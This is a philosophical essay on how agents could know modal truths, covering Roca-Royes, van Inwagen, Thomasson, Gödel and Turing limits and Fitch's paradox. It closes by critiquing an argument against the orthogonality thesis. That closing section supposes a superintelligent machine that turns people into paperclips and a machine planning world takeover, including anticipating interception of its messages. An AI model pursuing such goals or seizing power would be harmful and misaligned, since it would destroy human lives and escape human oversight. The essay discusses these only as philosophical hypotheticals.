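Roca-Royes has her own account of how we know what could happen to particular objects. She has a wooden table in her office that she calls Messy. It is not broken, but she knows that it could break, because a very similar table, Twin-Messy, did break. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. Twin-Messy broke.
2. Whatever happens is possible, so it was possible for Twin-Messy to break.
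3. Things made in similar ways from the same sort of material are susceptible to similar effects.
4. Messy was made in a similar way from the same sort of material.
5. So it is possible for Messy to break.

She learned that Twin-Messy broke by seeing it, and she accepts step 3 because nature has so far behaved uniformly. None of this requires insight into other possible worlds. But an agent who had never encountered wood, or anything like it, could not begin this reasoning, however intelligent it was.

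Intelligence still helps, because it lets an agent infer more from limited experience. Otávio Bueno and Scott Shalkowski consider the table that Ernest Hemingway wrote on in Key West. Few of us have seen an elephant sit on a table, but we know enough about elephants and wood to know that this one would have broken if a 26,000-pound elephant had sat on it. An agent that understood chemical bonds better could extend its knowledge in the same way to materials that nobody has yet made.

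It is hard to say which similarities matter. Messy and Twin-Messy are made of similar material, which is relevant to whether Messy could break. If both had once belonged to a duke, that similarity would be irrelevant. Roca-Royes explains which similarities matter in her own cases but accepts that she has not worked out a general rule. Her account is also deliberately modest. It covers concrete objects, and she treats abstract ones, such as numbers, separately. It doesn't settle whether there could be zombies, since nobody has come across a zombie, or anything known to be relevantly like one, from which to generalise.

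Bob Fischer thinks a person is justified in believing a claim about possibility as remote as that only if she is justified in believing a theory that implies it. To be justified in thinking that minds could exist without bodies, for example, she would need a good theory that implies they could, and she should choose between theories partly by how simple they are. Critics reply that people sometimes accept a theory because of what they already believe is possible. Berkeley found it inconceivable that a tree should exist unperceived, and he treated this as a reason to accept his theory. If Fischer is right, a more capable agent would know more about remote possibilities because it had better theories. But two such agents could still disagree if they gave simplicity different weights, which was also the difficulty for Chalmers's scrutability thesis.

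McLeod's *Modal Epistemology* describes Crawford Elder's more thorough empiricism. Elder holds that we learn from observation even the conditionals that Kripke considered a priori, such as that if water is H₂O, it is necessarily H₂O. He thinks that claims about essences have observable consequences that the corresponding non-modal claims lack. Colin McGinn denies this. He thinks that removing every "must" from a description of the world does not change the observations it predicts. If McGinn is right, no amount of observation could show an agent that silver must have its atomic number, rather than merely always having it.

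### Van Inwagen and remote possibilities

Peter van Inwagen accepts that we know a good deal about ordinary possibilities. According to Vallicella's *notes on van inwagen on modal epistemology*, van Inwagen is sure that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it did, that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, and that there could not be liquid wine bottles. He finds it mysterious how we know such things, and he doubts that we know anything about possibilities far removed from everyday life, such as whether a perfect being is possible or whether a person could exist without a body.

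Van Inwagen compares judging what is possible with judging distances by eye. People are good at telling how far away a tree is, but in ancient times they were just as confident about the distances to the Sun and the Moon, and were badly wrong. He thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they move from judging what is possible for tables to judging whether disembodied souls are possible. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) adds his suggestion that philosophers keep each other confident by not challenging such claims.

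One of van Inwagen's examples is transparent iron. A philosopher might imagine a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize for making it and holds up something that looks like a sheet of glass. But nothing in this scene makes the sheet iron, since it would look the same if the scientist were playing a joke on the audience. Van Inwagen thinks that imagining a world that really contains transparent iron would require describing the metal's structure in the sort of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity.

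His other well-known example, which *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes at length, is a naturally purple cow. Philosophers tend to say without hesitation that there could be one, but they have not asked whether there is a chemically possible purple pigment that a cow's body could produce and place in its coat, or whether the instructions for making it would fit into DNA that was still the DNA of a cow.

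Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out that van Inwagen is talking about what humans can know with their present abilities. It does not matter to him whether a god or other superhuman being could know more. So his conclusion does not apply directly to a much more capable agent, though his reasons might.

His complaint about the purple cow does not seem to apply to an agent that had designed the pigment and the gene for it, because that agent would have done exactly what he says philosophers fail to do. The comparison with distances also favours the agent. Astronomers eventually worked out how far away the Moon is by measurement and geometry, not by looking harder. The ancient mistakes therefore show the limits of judging distance by eye, and another method might succeed where that one failed.

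Transparent iron is a more complicated case. An agent with a full theory of metals could presumably work out whether solid iron could be transparent under the actual laws of nature. If it could not, the agent would still have to ask whether it could be under other laws. In a passage quoted in *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, van Inwagen allows that we might properly let constants such as Planck's vary when we imagine transparent iron, but he also thinks we do not know whether the laws could have been different. And if the agent imagines constants different enough to make the metal transparent, it has to decide whether the stuff is still iron, which it may not be able to settle just by knowing where every electron is.

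Additional detail helps even less with another of van Inwagen's arguments. A dualist says she could have existed in a world with nothing material in it. She would be immaterial in that world, and if whatever is immaterial is immaterial in every world where it exists, she must be immaterial in this one. A materialist says she could have existed in a world with nothing *immaterial* in it, and concludes by parallel reasoning that she is material. Both starting points sound harmless, but they cannot both be true if the other premises are. However fully an agent described either world, the two sides would still disagree about whether the person in it was the one making the argument. Van Inwagen thinks arguments from remote possibilities always end in stalemates like this. That may be too pessimistic, since an agent might find an independent reason to reject one of the premises, but it would not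 find that reason through greater powers of imagination.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also question whether we need so much detail. Van Inwagen follows Yablo in holding that to conceive of something we must imagine a world in which it is true. This assumes that whatever is possible is true in some complete world. Perhaps there are no complete worlds, because every possibility divides into more specific ones without end, just as there may be no instants if every stretch of time has shorter stretches within it. Even if there are complete worlds, we might learn that something is possible before inferring that it is true in one of them.

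Williamson's account gives them a better reason for wanting detail, because a search for contradictions has to be thorough. If you suppose that you drank one more cup of coffee today, you can keep almost everything you know about the world. A universe that contains only two metal spheres orbiting each other is a much bigger change, but you can still keep the laws of nature. It is harder to know what to keep in a universe where every piece of matter contains smaller pieces without end. So the further a possibility is from how things actually are, the harder it is to know about.

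But what is hard to know may still be knowable. Distance from the actual world also differs from distance from everyday life, since physics textbooks describe many strange situations that we know to be physically possible. A sceptic may insist that, however long we search, there might still be a contradiction we haven't found. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri answer that this would also cast doubt on whether Kennedy could have died a natural death. They think that a long record of failed attempts to find a contradiction in a theory can sometimes let us know that it is consistent. A more capable agent would have a longer and better record than ours, though its evidence would still be partly inductive. Decker (2006), in *Modality, Rationalism, and Conditionals*, argues that our knowledge of what is ideally conceivable is always a posteriori.

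Hawke (2016), in *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?*, gives an unusual argument in van Inwagen's favour. David Hume asked what entitles us to expect the next emerald to be green just because every emerald we have seen was green. Hawke answers that someone with only this evidence has reason to believe that green emeralds are possible, having seen some, but no reason to believe that yellow ones are. Hawke adds the principle that it is reasonable for a person to believe *p* if she has reason to think that *p* is possible and no reason to think that not-*p* is possible. So she may believe that the next emerald will be green. The argument depends on scepticism about remote possibilities, because if imagining a yellow emerald were enough to show that it was possible, the principle would not apply.

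This justification is available only to people who know rather little. An agent who knew enough chemistry to see how an emerald could form with a different colour would have reason to think that yellow emeralds are possible, and would need some other ground for expecting a green one. This is not an objection to Hawke, who is discussing someone with very limited evidence, but it means that this kind of scepticism limits only poorly informed reasoners.

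### Necessity as a matter of rules

All of these philosophers assume that people who talk about necessity are trying to describe something, but Amie Thomasson denies this. On her view, which she calls modal normativism, the point of saying that something is necessary is to express a rule for using words, or a consequence of such rules. "Necessarily, all bachelors are unmarried" expresses the rule that one may apply "bachelor" only where one may also apply "unmarried".

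If Thomasson is right, how we know what is necessary is not a mystery. A speaker who uses "bachelor" correctly already knows the rule for using it implicitly, and she knows it explicitly once she can express it by saying that bachelors are necessarily unmarried. Thomasson still lets us call that statement true, because for her "it is true that *p*" adds nothing to *p*.

Examples like water need a further explanation, since no rule of English mentions hydrogen. Alan Sidelle had already suggested one that fits a view of this sort. As McLeod explains, Sidelle accepts Kripke's inference but holds that its conditional premise is true by convention. On this view, we have in effect decided to count nothing as water unless it has the same composition as the water around us. Chemists discovered that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, but this is necessary because of our convention.

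There could not have been married bachelors even if we had used the word "bachelor" differently. If English speakers had used "bachelor" for all men, the sentence "some bachelors are married" would have been true, but it would have meant that some men are married. When we describe that situation, we follow our own rules for the word, so we still have to say that no bachelor in it is married.

Intelligence has a limited role on this view. The rules of a language may have consequences that are very hard to work out, and a more intelligent agent would find more of them. Any agent that mastered our rules and knew the relevant chemistry could in principle know what we call necessary. An agent with different rules would not be mistaken. If its word for water covered anything clear and drinkable, it could truly say in its own language that "water" might have been XYZ, without contradicting us.

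Mallozzi and colleagues raise the worry that the rules will not settle everything philosophers want to know. Someone could master the use of "water", and know all the chemistry, without being able to tell whether water could have contained carbon. Sidelle's convention would settle that question, if we have such a convention. But it is harder to believe that the dispute over zombies is about how to use the word "conscious", because people who argue about whether a physical duplicate of a person could lack experiences think they are arguing about experiences. If Thomasson is right, and our rules do not cover the case, a more capable agent would have nothing to discover. It could only propose a new rule, and we could ask whether the rule would be useful, but not whether it was correct.

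### More than one kind of possibility

Justin Clarke-Doane has doubts about the question itself, not our means of answering it. Mallozzi and colleagues note that calling metaphysical possibility the widest or absolute kind is a metaphor, and Clarke-Doane criticises such labels. Logic alone does not rule out water that is not H₂O. If logical consistency is as real a kind of possibility as any other, then there is a legitimate sense in which water could have been something else, and metaphysical possibility is just one of several narrower kinds.

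Clarke-Doane compares the situation with geometry. According to Euclid's parallel postulate, exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line that does not pass through the point. The postulate is true in Euclid's geometry and false in other, equally consistent geometries. A mathematician who knows this has no further fact to learn about whether the postulate is *really* true, apart from which geometry fits physical space. In the same way, "water is H₂O" may be necessary in one sense and not in another, with nothing more to find out.

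Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri instead define metaphysical possibility as the most general kind of possibility that does not depend on anyone's knowledge. This definition does not guarantee that the usual examples fit it. If logical possibility is also independent of what anyone knows, it has a better claim to be the most general kind, and then water is not necessarily H₂O in the sense defined. There might also be no most general kind. The critics of Williamson's equivalences already go part of the way towards accepting a more general kind of possibility than the usual one, since they think we can reason sensibly about what would have happened if gold had had a different atomic number, which is impossible in the usual sense.

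We therefore have to say which kind of possibility we mean when we ask whether a capable agent would know what is possible. Such an agent might know that water without hydrogen is logically possible, but that it is impossible under the laws of nature and also impossible given how we use the word "water" and what chemists have found. If Clarke-Doane is right, an agent that could answer in this way for every kind of possibility would know everything there is to know about the matter.

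The agent might still have to choose between kinds of necessity. Materialists claim that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience. If this means that the facts about experience follow from the physical facts by logic alone, materialism is false for an uninteresting reason, since even "this is not green" does not follow from "this is red all over" by logic alone. If it means only that the laws of nature connect them, most dualists can agree. Materialists and dualists need a kind of necessity somewhere between these two to state their dispute, and an agent that knew everything that is possible in each sense would not thereby know which sense materialists ought to have in mind.

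## What a sufficiently capable agent could and could not know

Even if reasoning can in principle establish every modal truth, there may be no agent that would know them all. Different truths may need different reasoners, just as every door in a town may have a key although no key opens every door. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- Knowability in principle: for every modal truth, some possible reasoner could know it.
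- Separate thresholds: for every modal truth, there is a level of ability at and above which every reasoner would know it.
- A single threshold: there is one level of ability at and above which every reasoner would know every modal truth.

Ability here means speed, memory and skill at finding and following arguments. Even if every truth is knowable in principle, it does not follow that each has a threshold of ability above which any agent would know it. A reasoner may know something because of an unusual starting belief or an experience that others lack, rather than superior ability. Even if each truth does have a threshold, it does not follow that one threshold is enough for all of them. The thresholds may rise without limit, just as every whole number is smaller than some other but none is larger than all the rest.

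Chalmers's definition of ideal conceivability requires only a justification that no better reasoning would defeat, so it doesn't need a best possible reasoner. A correct proof provides such a justification, because a better mathematician might shorten it but could not find a mistake in it. The definition applies to one statement at a time, so it allows each a priori truth to be known by some reasoner without any single reasoner knowing them all.

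### What no algorithm can list

We can prove that there is no single threshold of capability for a large class of agents, the computable ones. An agent is computable if a computer program with unlimited time and memory could list every conclusion the agent would ever settle on. There is no limit on how fast or ingenious such an agent can be.

The proof concerns Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a finite table of rules determines what it does in each of its finitely many states. Some machines eventually halt, and others run for ever. A survey of research on small machines, *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), contains a short argument about formal theories that also works for agents:

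1. Take any computable agent that makes no mistakes about which machines halt.
2. Build a machine M that goes through the agent's conclusions one by one and halts if it finds "M never halts" among them. (A standard theorem guarantees that a machine can use a description of itself in this way.)
3. If the agent ever concluded that M never halts, M would find this conclusion and halt, and the agent would have made a mistake.
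4. So the agent never concludes this, and M never halts.

So M never halts, and the agent does not know it. This is a truth of arithmetic, because we can code the machine's rules and tape as numbers. On the usual view, truths of arithmetic are necessary. "Necessarily, M never halts" is therefore a modal truth that the agent does not know, so no computable agent knows every modal truth.

Kurt Gödel proved the first results of this kind in 1931, and Alfred Tarski's work on truth leads to the same limit. Avron (2020) explains in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses* that, by Tarski's theorem, no formal system has all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods as its theorems. A program can list every truth of arithmetic by listing every sentence, but an agent that accepted each statement along with its denial would not know any of them.

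Someone who doubts that arithmetic is necessary can make the same point about logical possibility. A program that works through all proofs in elementary logic can list every sentence that leads to a contradiction. If another program could list all the consistent sentences and no others, we could test any sentence for contradiction by running both programs and waiting to see which list it appeared on. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such general test exists. So a computable agent can eventually find any contradiction that exists, but there will be consistent descriptions that it never knows to be consistent.

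The agent could assume that every machine runs forever and correct itself whenever it sees one halt. Its answer about each machine would eventually be right. But this method would never let it rule out that a machine still running will halt later, so the agent could not use it to know that a machine runs forever.

To go through the argument about M for itself, the agent would have to know which program lists its conclusions and that its conclusions about halting are never mistaken. Avron considers a person who learns which formal system contains exactly the arithmetic he could have known up to that time. The person can now infer truths that the system leaves out. But learning this has changed him, so a different system describes what he can know now, and that system leaves out other truths.

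### A machine with 748 states

M depends on the agent, but there are also fixed examples. Mathematicians can carry out almost all their proofs in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 748 states that works through the proofs of ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, this machine runs for ever, but ZF cannot prove that it does, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

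The number of states has fallen. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) described a machine with 7,910 states. Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* credits Stefan O'Rear with the result for 748 states and Johannes Riebel with a careful write-up that removed three more states. bbchallenge's *Logical independence* lists later improvements, down to 432 states in August 2025, although Blanchard and colleagues treat that figure as awaiting verification. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports Aaronson's conjecture that 20 states are enough.

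Blanchard and colleagues settled which five-state machines halt. Of the 181,385,789 machines they had to consider, the longest-running one that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. They needed individual proofs for 13 machines, including one that enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. In 1990 Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result. A 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false once looked just as hard to settle, but the computer-checked proof of November 2026 shows that it runs for ever. People can easily mistake a very hard problem for an impossible one, so it matters that the limit on ZF has been proved rather than inferred from failed attempts.

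But an agent need not be limited to ZF. Most people who work with ZF are confident that it is consistent, and so that the 748-state machine runs for ever. An agent could prove this in a stronger theory. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) gives a simpler example. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency, but second-order arithmetic can prove it, and third-order arithmetic can prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Each of these truths is within reach of some reasoner, but the argument about M rules out a computable agent that knows them all.

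### Reasoners who are not computable

A rationalist can accept all this and look for more powerful reasoners. Chalmers suggests that our ignorance of certain arithmetical truths may just reflect how far we can count, in an extended sense of counting. We can build a sequence of theories that starts with the standard axioms of arithmetic, T₀. T₁ adds to T₀ the statement that T₀ is consistent, T₂ adds to T₁ the statement that T₁ is consistent, and so on. T_ω combines all the finite stages, and T_ω₊₁ adds the statement that T_ω is consistent. The ordinals are the numbers that continue the count in this way. Turing showed in 1939 that any true statement that a machine never halts has a proof at stage ω + 1 of some such sequence, and in 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the idea, with stronger new axioms, to every truth of arithmetic.

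Some path through the stages leads to each truth, but choosing that path can take as much knowledge as the truth itself, so this is not a method for finding out everything. To state that T_ω is consistent, we need a program that lists the earlier stages, and many different programs can do this. Turing chose the program to suit the statement he wanted to prove. Roughly, it lists the stages in the normal order for as long as the machine in question keeps running, and does something else if the machine halts. Someone who doesn't already know that the machine runs for ever cannot tell that the program lists the stages correctly.

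Another suggestion is that a reasoner could check infinitely many cases. It would test the first even number against Goldbach's conjecture in half a minute, the next in a quarter of a minute, and so on, so that after one minute it had tested them all. Bertrand Russell thought that feats like this were only medically impossible. This story has a first step, so it avoids the fault that ruined the grim reaper story. By nesting these searches inside one another, such a reasoner could settle every question in arithmetic.

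A being that could complete infinite surveys would still not know everything. A machine with the same ability could search the being's conclusions and halt if it found the conclusion that the machine never halts. The argument about M applies again, so the being misses a truth about a machine of its own kind. A stronger reasoner might know that truth but would miss others, which fits Chalmers's suspicion that there is no best possible reasoner. What is knowable in principle also depends on which reasoners are possible. If nothing could complete infinitely many steps in a minute, this being is not a possible knower of anything. Whether anything could is a modal question that philosophers have not settled.

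Gödel's theorems bear on whether human beings are computable agents. Gödel thought they left two alternatives, which may both be true: either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle. *Gödel's Disjunction* (Satzer 2017) explains the reasoning. If an algorithm could produce every theorem people can prove, those theorems would form a consistent formal system. Some statements would be undecidable in that system, so no human being could decide them either. Gödel favoured the first alternative but never established it, and most experts reject the arguments for it that J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later gave.

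Avron doubts that what people can prove forms a definite totality, since people disagree about axioms and change their minds. This is a good objection to Gödel's two alternatives, but it does not affect the limit on computable agents, which concerns one agent at a time and a definite list of its conclusions.

### The continuum hypothesis and the order of discovery

Chalmers also replies, for the hardest cases, that some undecided statements are neither true nor false. This is not very plausible for the 748-state machine, which it seems must either halt at some step or run for ever. It is more plausible for the continuum hypothesis. Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, says that set theorists know how to build worlds of sets in which the hypothesis is true and worlds in which it is false, and how to get from one to the other. Hamkins thinks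 this knowledge answers the question, and that there is no further fact about which of these worlds is the right one.

Hamkins also describes a history in which mathematicians would have accepted the continuum hypothesis. Newton and Leibniz based calculus on infinitesimals, supposed numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In Hamkins's history, they explained that infinitesimals belong to a larger number system, the hyperreal numbers, which obeys the same laws as the ordinary one and fills every gap in it. By 1900, mathematicians would have wanted axioms that describe this system uniquely, as they did for the ordinary numbers. There is a unique smallest system of the required kind if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. These mathematicians would therefore have adopted the hypothesis as an axiom, and would later have regarded worlds without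 it as oddities.

Hamkins notes a result by Esterle that weakens the story slightly. One such number system fits inside all the others whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the imaginary mathematicians might eventually have decided that they could do without the hypothesis. Still, they seem no less intelligent than the real ones, since they only discovered things in a different order. If Hamkins is right that there is no further fact, neither community is missing one. If the hypothesis is definitely true or definitely false, then two equally able communities could hold different views about a necessary truth, and it is not obvious that greater ability is what either would need.

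### Creatures with other axioms

In *Absolute Provability and Safe Knowledge of Axioms* (2016), Timothy Williamson argues that some possible creature could know any given mathematical truth. By his definition, which *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* reports, a hypothesis is absolutely decidable if someone could in principle know it or its negation "by a normal mathematical process". Accepting a new axiom is one such process, though an uncommon one. The argument then goes roughly like this:

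1. Let A be any mathematical truth, however far it is from anything we can prove.
2. There could be creatures with brains much like ours who find A obvious, as we find it obvious that every number has a successor, and who accept it as an axiom.
3. Their belief could not easily have been false. A is necessary, so it is true in every situation they might have been in, and we can suppose that they were not at all likely to find some falsehood obvious instead.
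4. A belief that someone holds in this safe way is knowledge.
5. So some possible creature could know A.

Williamson says, in a passage that Hamkins quotes, that tossing a coin to decide whether the continuum hypothesis is true would not do, because we want to know the answer and not just have a belief about it. Unlike someone who tosses a coin, the creatures in the argument are firmly disposed to believe A, and A could not have been false.

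They may still seem merely lucky. Berry imagines creatures called mathoids who find Fermat's last theorem so obvious that they see no need to prove it. They strike us as unreasonable, but Berry found nothing in the literature that draws a principled line between them and people who reason well a priori. Bealer would presumably compare them to his creature that receives correct answers by telepathy, and deny that they have any reason for their belief. But we don't prove our own axioms either. If finding an axiom obvious and being safely right about it is enough for us, Williamson can ask why it isn't enough for them. Raatikainen, reviewing the book in which the argument appeared, describes it as a slippery slope, with no principled place to stop idealising, so that every mathematical truth ends up provable in principle.

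If the argument works, it supports the view that truths are knowable in principle, at least in mathematics. It doesn't conflict with the limit on computable agents, because it uses a different creature for each truth. Each creature can be computable, since adding one true axiom to a program that lists theorems gives another such program.

But the argument gives no support to separate thresholds, and I think it counts against them if anything does.

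The creatures who know A are no more intelligent than we are. They have a different sense of what is obvious, which an agent with a thousand times their ability might not share. Other creatures could find the negation of A obvious in the same way. They would be wrong, but if their other axioms imply neither A nor its negation, they would never run into a contradiction.

Real mathematicians differ like this on a smaller scale. Avron reports that some think they can see that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and says that he and many others have no such ability. The difference also affects what they can know about simple arithmetic. Someone who knows that a strong axiom of infinity is true can infer that a machine searching for a contradiction in set theory with that axiom will run for ever. Someone who doubts the axiom cannot infer this from it, even if she is the better mathematician.

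### Truths that nobody knows

Ann could not know both that there was a coin under the sofa and that she didn't know it was there. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published an argument that applies the same idea to everyone. Let Kp mean that someone at some time knows that p, and suppose that p is true but nobody ever knows it. For example, p might be that an even number of raindrops fell on Rome on the day Caesar died. Then p ∧ ¬Kp is true, but by Fitch's argument nobody could know that conjunction.

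1. Suppose that someone did: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so Kp and K¬Kp.
3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other, so nobody could know that p ∧ ¬Kp.

Fitch's argument shows that if every truth is knowable, every truth is known. Williamson (1987), in *On knowledge of the unknowable*, points out that this is awkward for philosophers who want to say that all truths are knowable but not that all are known. Neil Tennant tried to avoid this result by restricting the claim that truths are knowable. In *Tennant on knowable truth*, Williamson replies that the restricted claim has the same unwelcome consequences, by a more complicated version of Fitch's argument.

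Unknowable truths may be a problem even for modal rationalists, who claim only that modal truths are knowable. The truth about the raindrops is contingent, and anyone can know that the number could have been even without anybody knowing it. But we can turn a contingent truth into a necessary one by naming the world in which it holds. If w is the actual world, then "in w, the number was even and nobody ever knew" is true in every possible world.

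Dorothy Edgington suggested that someone in a different situation could know a truth like this. Williamson objects that it is hard to see how such a person could think about situation w in particular, because she cannot point to it and countless other situations are very much like it.

Chalmers avoids the need to point by using a complete description D. He claims that the conditional "if D, then the number was even and nobody ever knew" is a priori. A person can know this conditional without believing D, and so without knowing anything about the actual raindrops. This answers Fitch's argument if some possible reasoner could take in a complete description of a world. But rationalists then give up the claim that someone could know each truth, and claim only that someone could know how it follows from a description.

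Fitch's argument shows that an agent that misses one truth must also miss another. It doesn't rule out an agent that knows every truth, because such an agent would have no unknown truths for the argument to apply to. A computable agent that is right about halting does not know that M never halts, so it also cannot know that M never halts *and* that it doesn't know this, though another agent could know both.

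### Missing concepts

Bealer's woman who had never seen grey lacked only one shade. Other creatures might have a whole colour sense unlike ours, and call two of their colours "zib" and "zab". We could perhaps work out that no surface could look entirely zib and entirely zab at once, if those are two different ways for a whole surface to look. But colours also differ in how they mix. Purple looks both reddish and bluish, while it seems that no colour could look both reddish and greenish. Whether any colour could look both zibbish and zabbish is presumably a modal fact of the same kind, and we would have to know how zib and zab look to find out.

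More ability would not obviously help. An agent that understood the creatures' brains perfectly might predict that they will never report seeing such a colour, but that is different from knowing that there could not be one. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade, but someone who has never had any experience of that kind cannot fill the gap this way.

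Chalmers regards a lack of concepts as a contingent limitation, which we can set aside because other possible creatures have the concepts. This is enough for knowability in principle, but it helps with separate thresholds only if we count having the right experiences as part of being capable. In that case, capable agents know about zib and zab partly because we have defined them as agents that do. A very capable agent might be able to give itself the experience, but it would first need a reason to.

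An agent could also lack something that every modal judgement needs. Crispin Wright imagines a Cautious Man, who follows proofs as well as anyone and accepts their conclusions. He agrees that 7 + 5 = 12 and never expects to find an exception. He may even admit that he cannot imagine one. But he will not say that there *couldn't* be one, because his failure to imagine it might only reflect the limits of his imagination.

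Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, notes the common worry that when a person finds something inconceivable, her cognitive limits may explain this better than its being impossible. Steffensen nevertheless thinks philosophers have dismissed inconceivability too quickly as a guide to impossibility, and offers three models of how it could justify a belief that something is impossible.

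More proofs would not make the Cautious Man less cautious, since he already accepts their conclusions and none of them contains the word "necessarily". We could give him a rule that lets him add the word to anything he has proved without relying on observation, but he could reasonably ask why he should accept it. The rule also fails for the truth that Julius, if he existed, invented the zip, which is a priori but not necessary. So the rule needs an exception for cases like this, and to identify them he would have to make the sort of judgement he refuses to make.

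Perhaps he already makes it in practice. If he has seven eggs and wonders how many he would have if he had bought five more, he will presumably use the fact that 7 + 5 = 12. If he relies on arithmetic under every supposition, however strange, he treats it as something that would be true whatever else were the case, which is what Hill takes necessity to be. But if he won't rely on it under strange suppositions, he will be unable to work out what would follow from them, which other people can do.

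Thomasson could say that a man who relies on arithmetic everywhere follows a rule he declines to put into words, and that he is not ignorant of any fact. Rationalists who think necessity is more than a rule have to say that he is ignorant of a great many facts, even though he has made no mistakes in his proofs.

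## The argument that an agent who knows modal facts would know moral facts

Most people would expect a very intelligent machine to know that there could not be a married bachelor, though the Cautious Man will not say that anything is necessary. In April 2023 Matthew Adelstein, blogging as Bentham's Bulldog, argued that a machine with such modal knowledge could also find out what is right and wrong.

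He was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had put forward about a decade earlier. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which therefore turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

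Many people who worry about AI regard the thesis as obvious, but Adelstein gives it only about an even chance of being true. He thinks that if some things really are worth pursuing, a mind vastly cleverer than ours would realise this and, if rational, pursue them. One objection is that the machine might get better at achieving its goals without getting better at judging them. One of Adelstein's replies is that a machine could hardly take over the world without knowing calculus or knowing that bachelors can't be married. He holds that these mathematical and modal facts are non-natural, and concludes that if the machine can discover them, it can discover the non-natural moral facts too.

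### The argument in steps

We can set the argument out like this:

1. A machine able to take over the world would know many mathematical and modal facts.
2. Mathematical and modal facts are non-natural. They do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and they are not facts of the kind that natural science describes.
3. There are moral facts, and they are non-natural too.
4. An agent that can find out non-natural facts of one kind can find out non-natural facts of the other kinds.
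5. So the machine could find out the moral facts.

Premise 3 is moral realism, which Adelstein thinks is about 85 per cent likely to be true. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on moral realism* argues that none of his arguments for it succeed. The argument needs this premise, as a distinction drawn by the mathematician Olle Häggström helps to show. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he separates being able to consider whether a statement is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine could consider whether killing people is wrong. But if nothing is objectively wrong, its intelligence would help it avoid concluding that killing is, just as it would help it avoid concluding that the moon is made of green cheese.

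Premise 4 requires the machine's ability to be general, since a machine can be brilliant at chess but useless at everything else. Adelstein expects it to be general because the machines people fear most are those that quickly become good at reasoning about everything. He sees no more reason to expect a machine that reasons well only about getting what it wants than one that reasons well about everything except black holes. He admits that we can imagine an otherwise perfect reasoner that rejects evolution, as some clever people do, but we would still expect a superintelligent machine to accept it.

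Evolution may not be a good comparison, though. A machine that rejected it would keep making bad predictions about bacteria and fossils, and could learn from these errors. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, points out that ethics never provides this kind of feedback. A machine that learned to reason well by having its mistakes corrected might not reason well about subjects where nothing corrects them.

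Calling modal and moral facts "non-natural" does not help much here, because the term means only that they are not natural facts. Wasps and squid are both invertebrates, but a person who knows how to catch wasps may not know how to catch squid. Premise 4 is supported only if an agent can come to know modal and moral facts in similar ways.

Whether an agent who knows modal facts would also know moral facts depends on how we know modal facts. If Williamson is right, we know them through our ability to judge what would have happened if things had been different. A machine could have that ability perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the outcome would have been good. If Thomasson is right, the machine learns what is necessary by mastering the rules for using words, and premise 2 is false or misleading, because there is no separate realm of modal facts to discover. Bealer's account suits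 Adelstein best, because full understanding could bring true intuitions about "wrong" as well as "red". But Bealer gives no reason to think that intelligence brings full understanding.

### Would the machine know the modal facts?

Premise 1 is true of some modal facts. A machine trying to take over the world would have to know which of its plans could work, how much weight a bridge could bear and whether a rival could intercept its messages. Even van Inwagen thinks people know a good deal about possibilities like these. But the machine would not need to know whether there could be zombies or whether a god exists in every possible world, since no plan for seizing power depends on the answers.

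We can't learn much from the fact about bachelors, because a machine needs only to understand the word to know it. The moral equivalent is something like "murder is wrongful killing", which a machine could learn from a dictionary without knowing which killings are wrongful. Calculus is harder, but people can check its proofs line by line and see whether bridges designed with it stay up. They have no comparable way to check whether zombies are possible.

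Adelstein does mention one disputed modal question, in a reply to critics who had cited intelligent psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not make anyone moral. He says that intelligent people also disagree about type-A physicalism (called type-A materialism above), the view that zombies are not even conceivable. A superintelligent machine would presumably settle that question, he argues, so disagreement among intelligent people about a question doesn't show that perfect rationality would leave it open.

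That is a fair reply to the critics, but it relies heavily on the word "presumably". If the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction, a better reasoner might well find it. If it doesn't, the machine would have to confirm that there is none, and then settle the dispute over strong necessities. More intelligence might end that dispute, but we cannot take this for granted in an argument about what intelligence can do.

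Adelstein therefore has a problem, because the modal facts the machine would surely know are not much like the moral claims people argue about. The machine might not be able to settle the modal claims that are more like those moral claims, such as the claim that zombies are possible.

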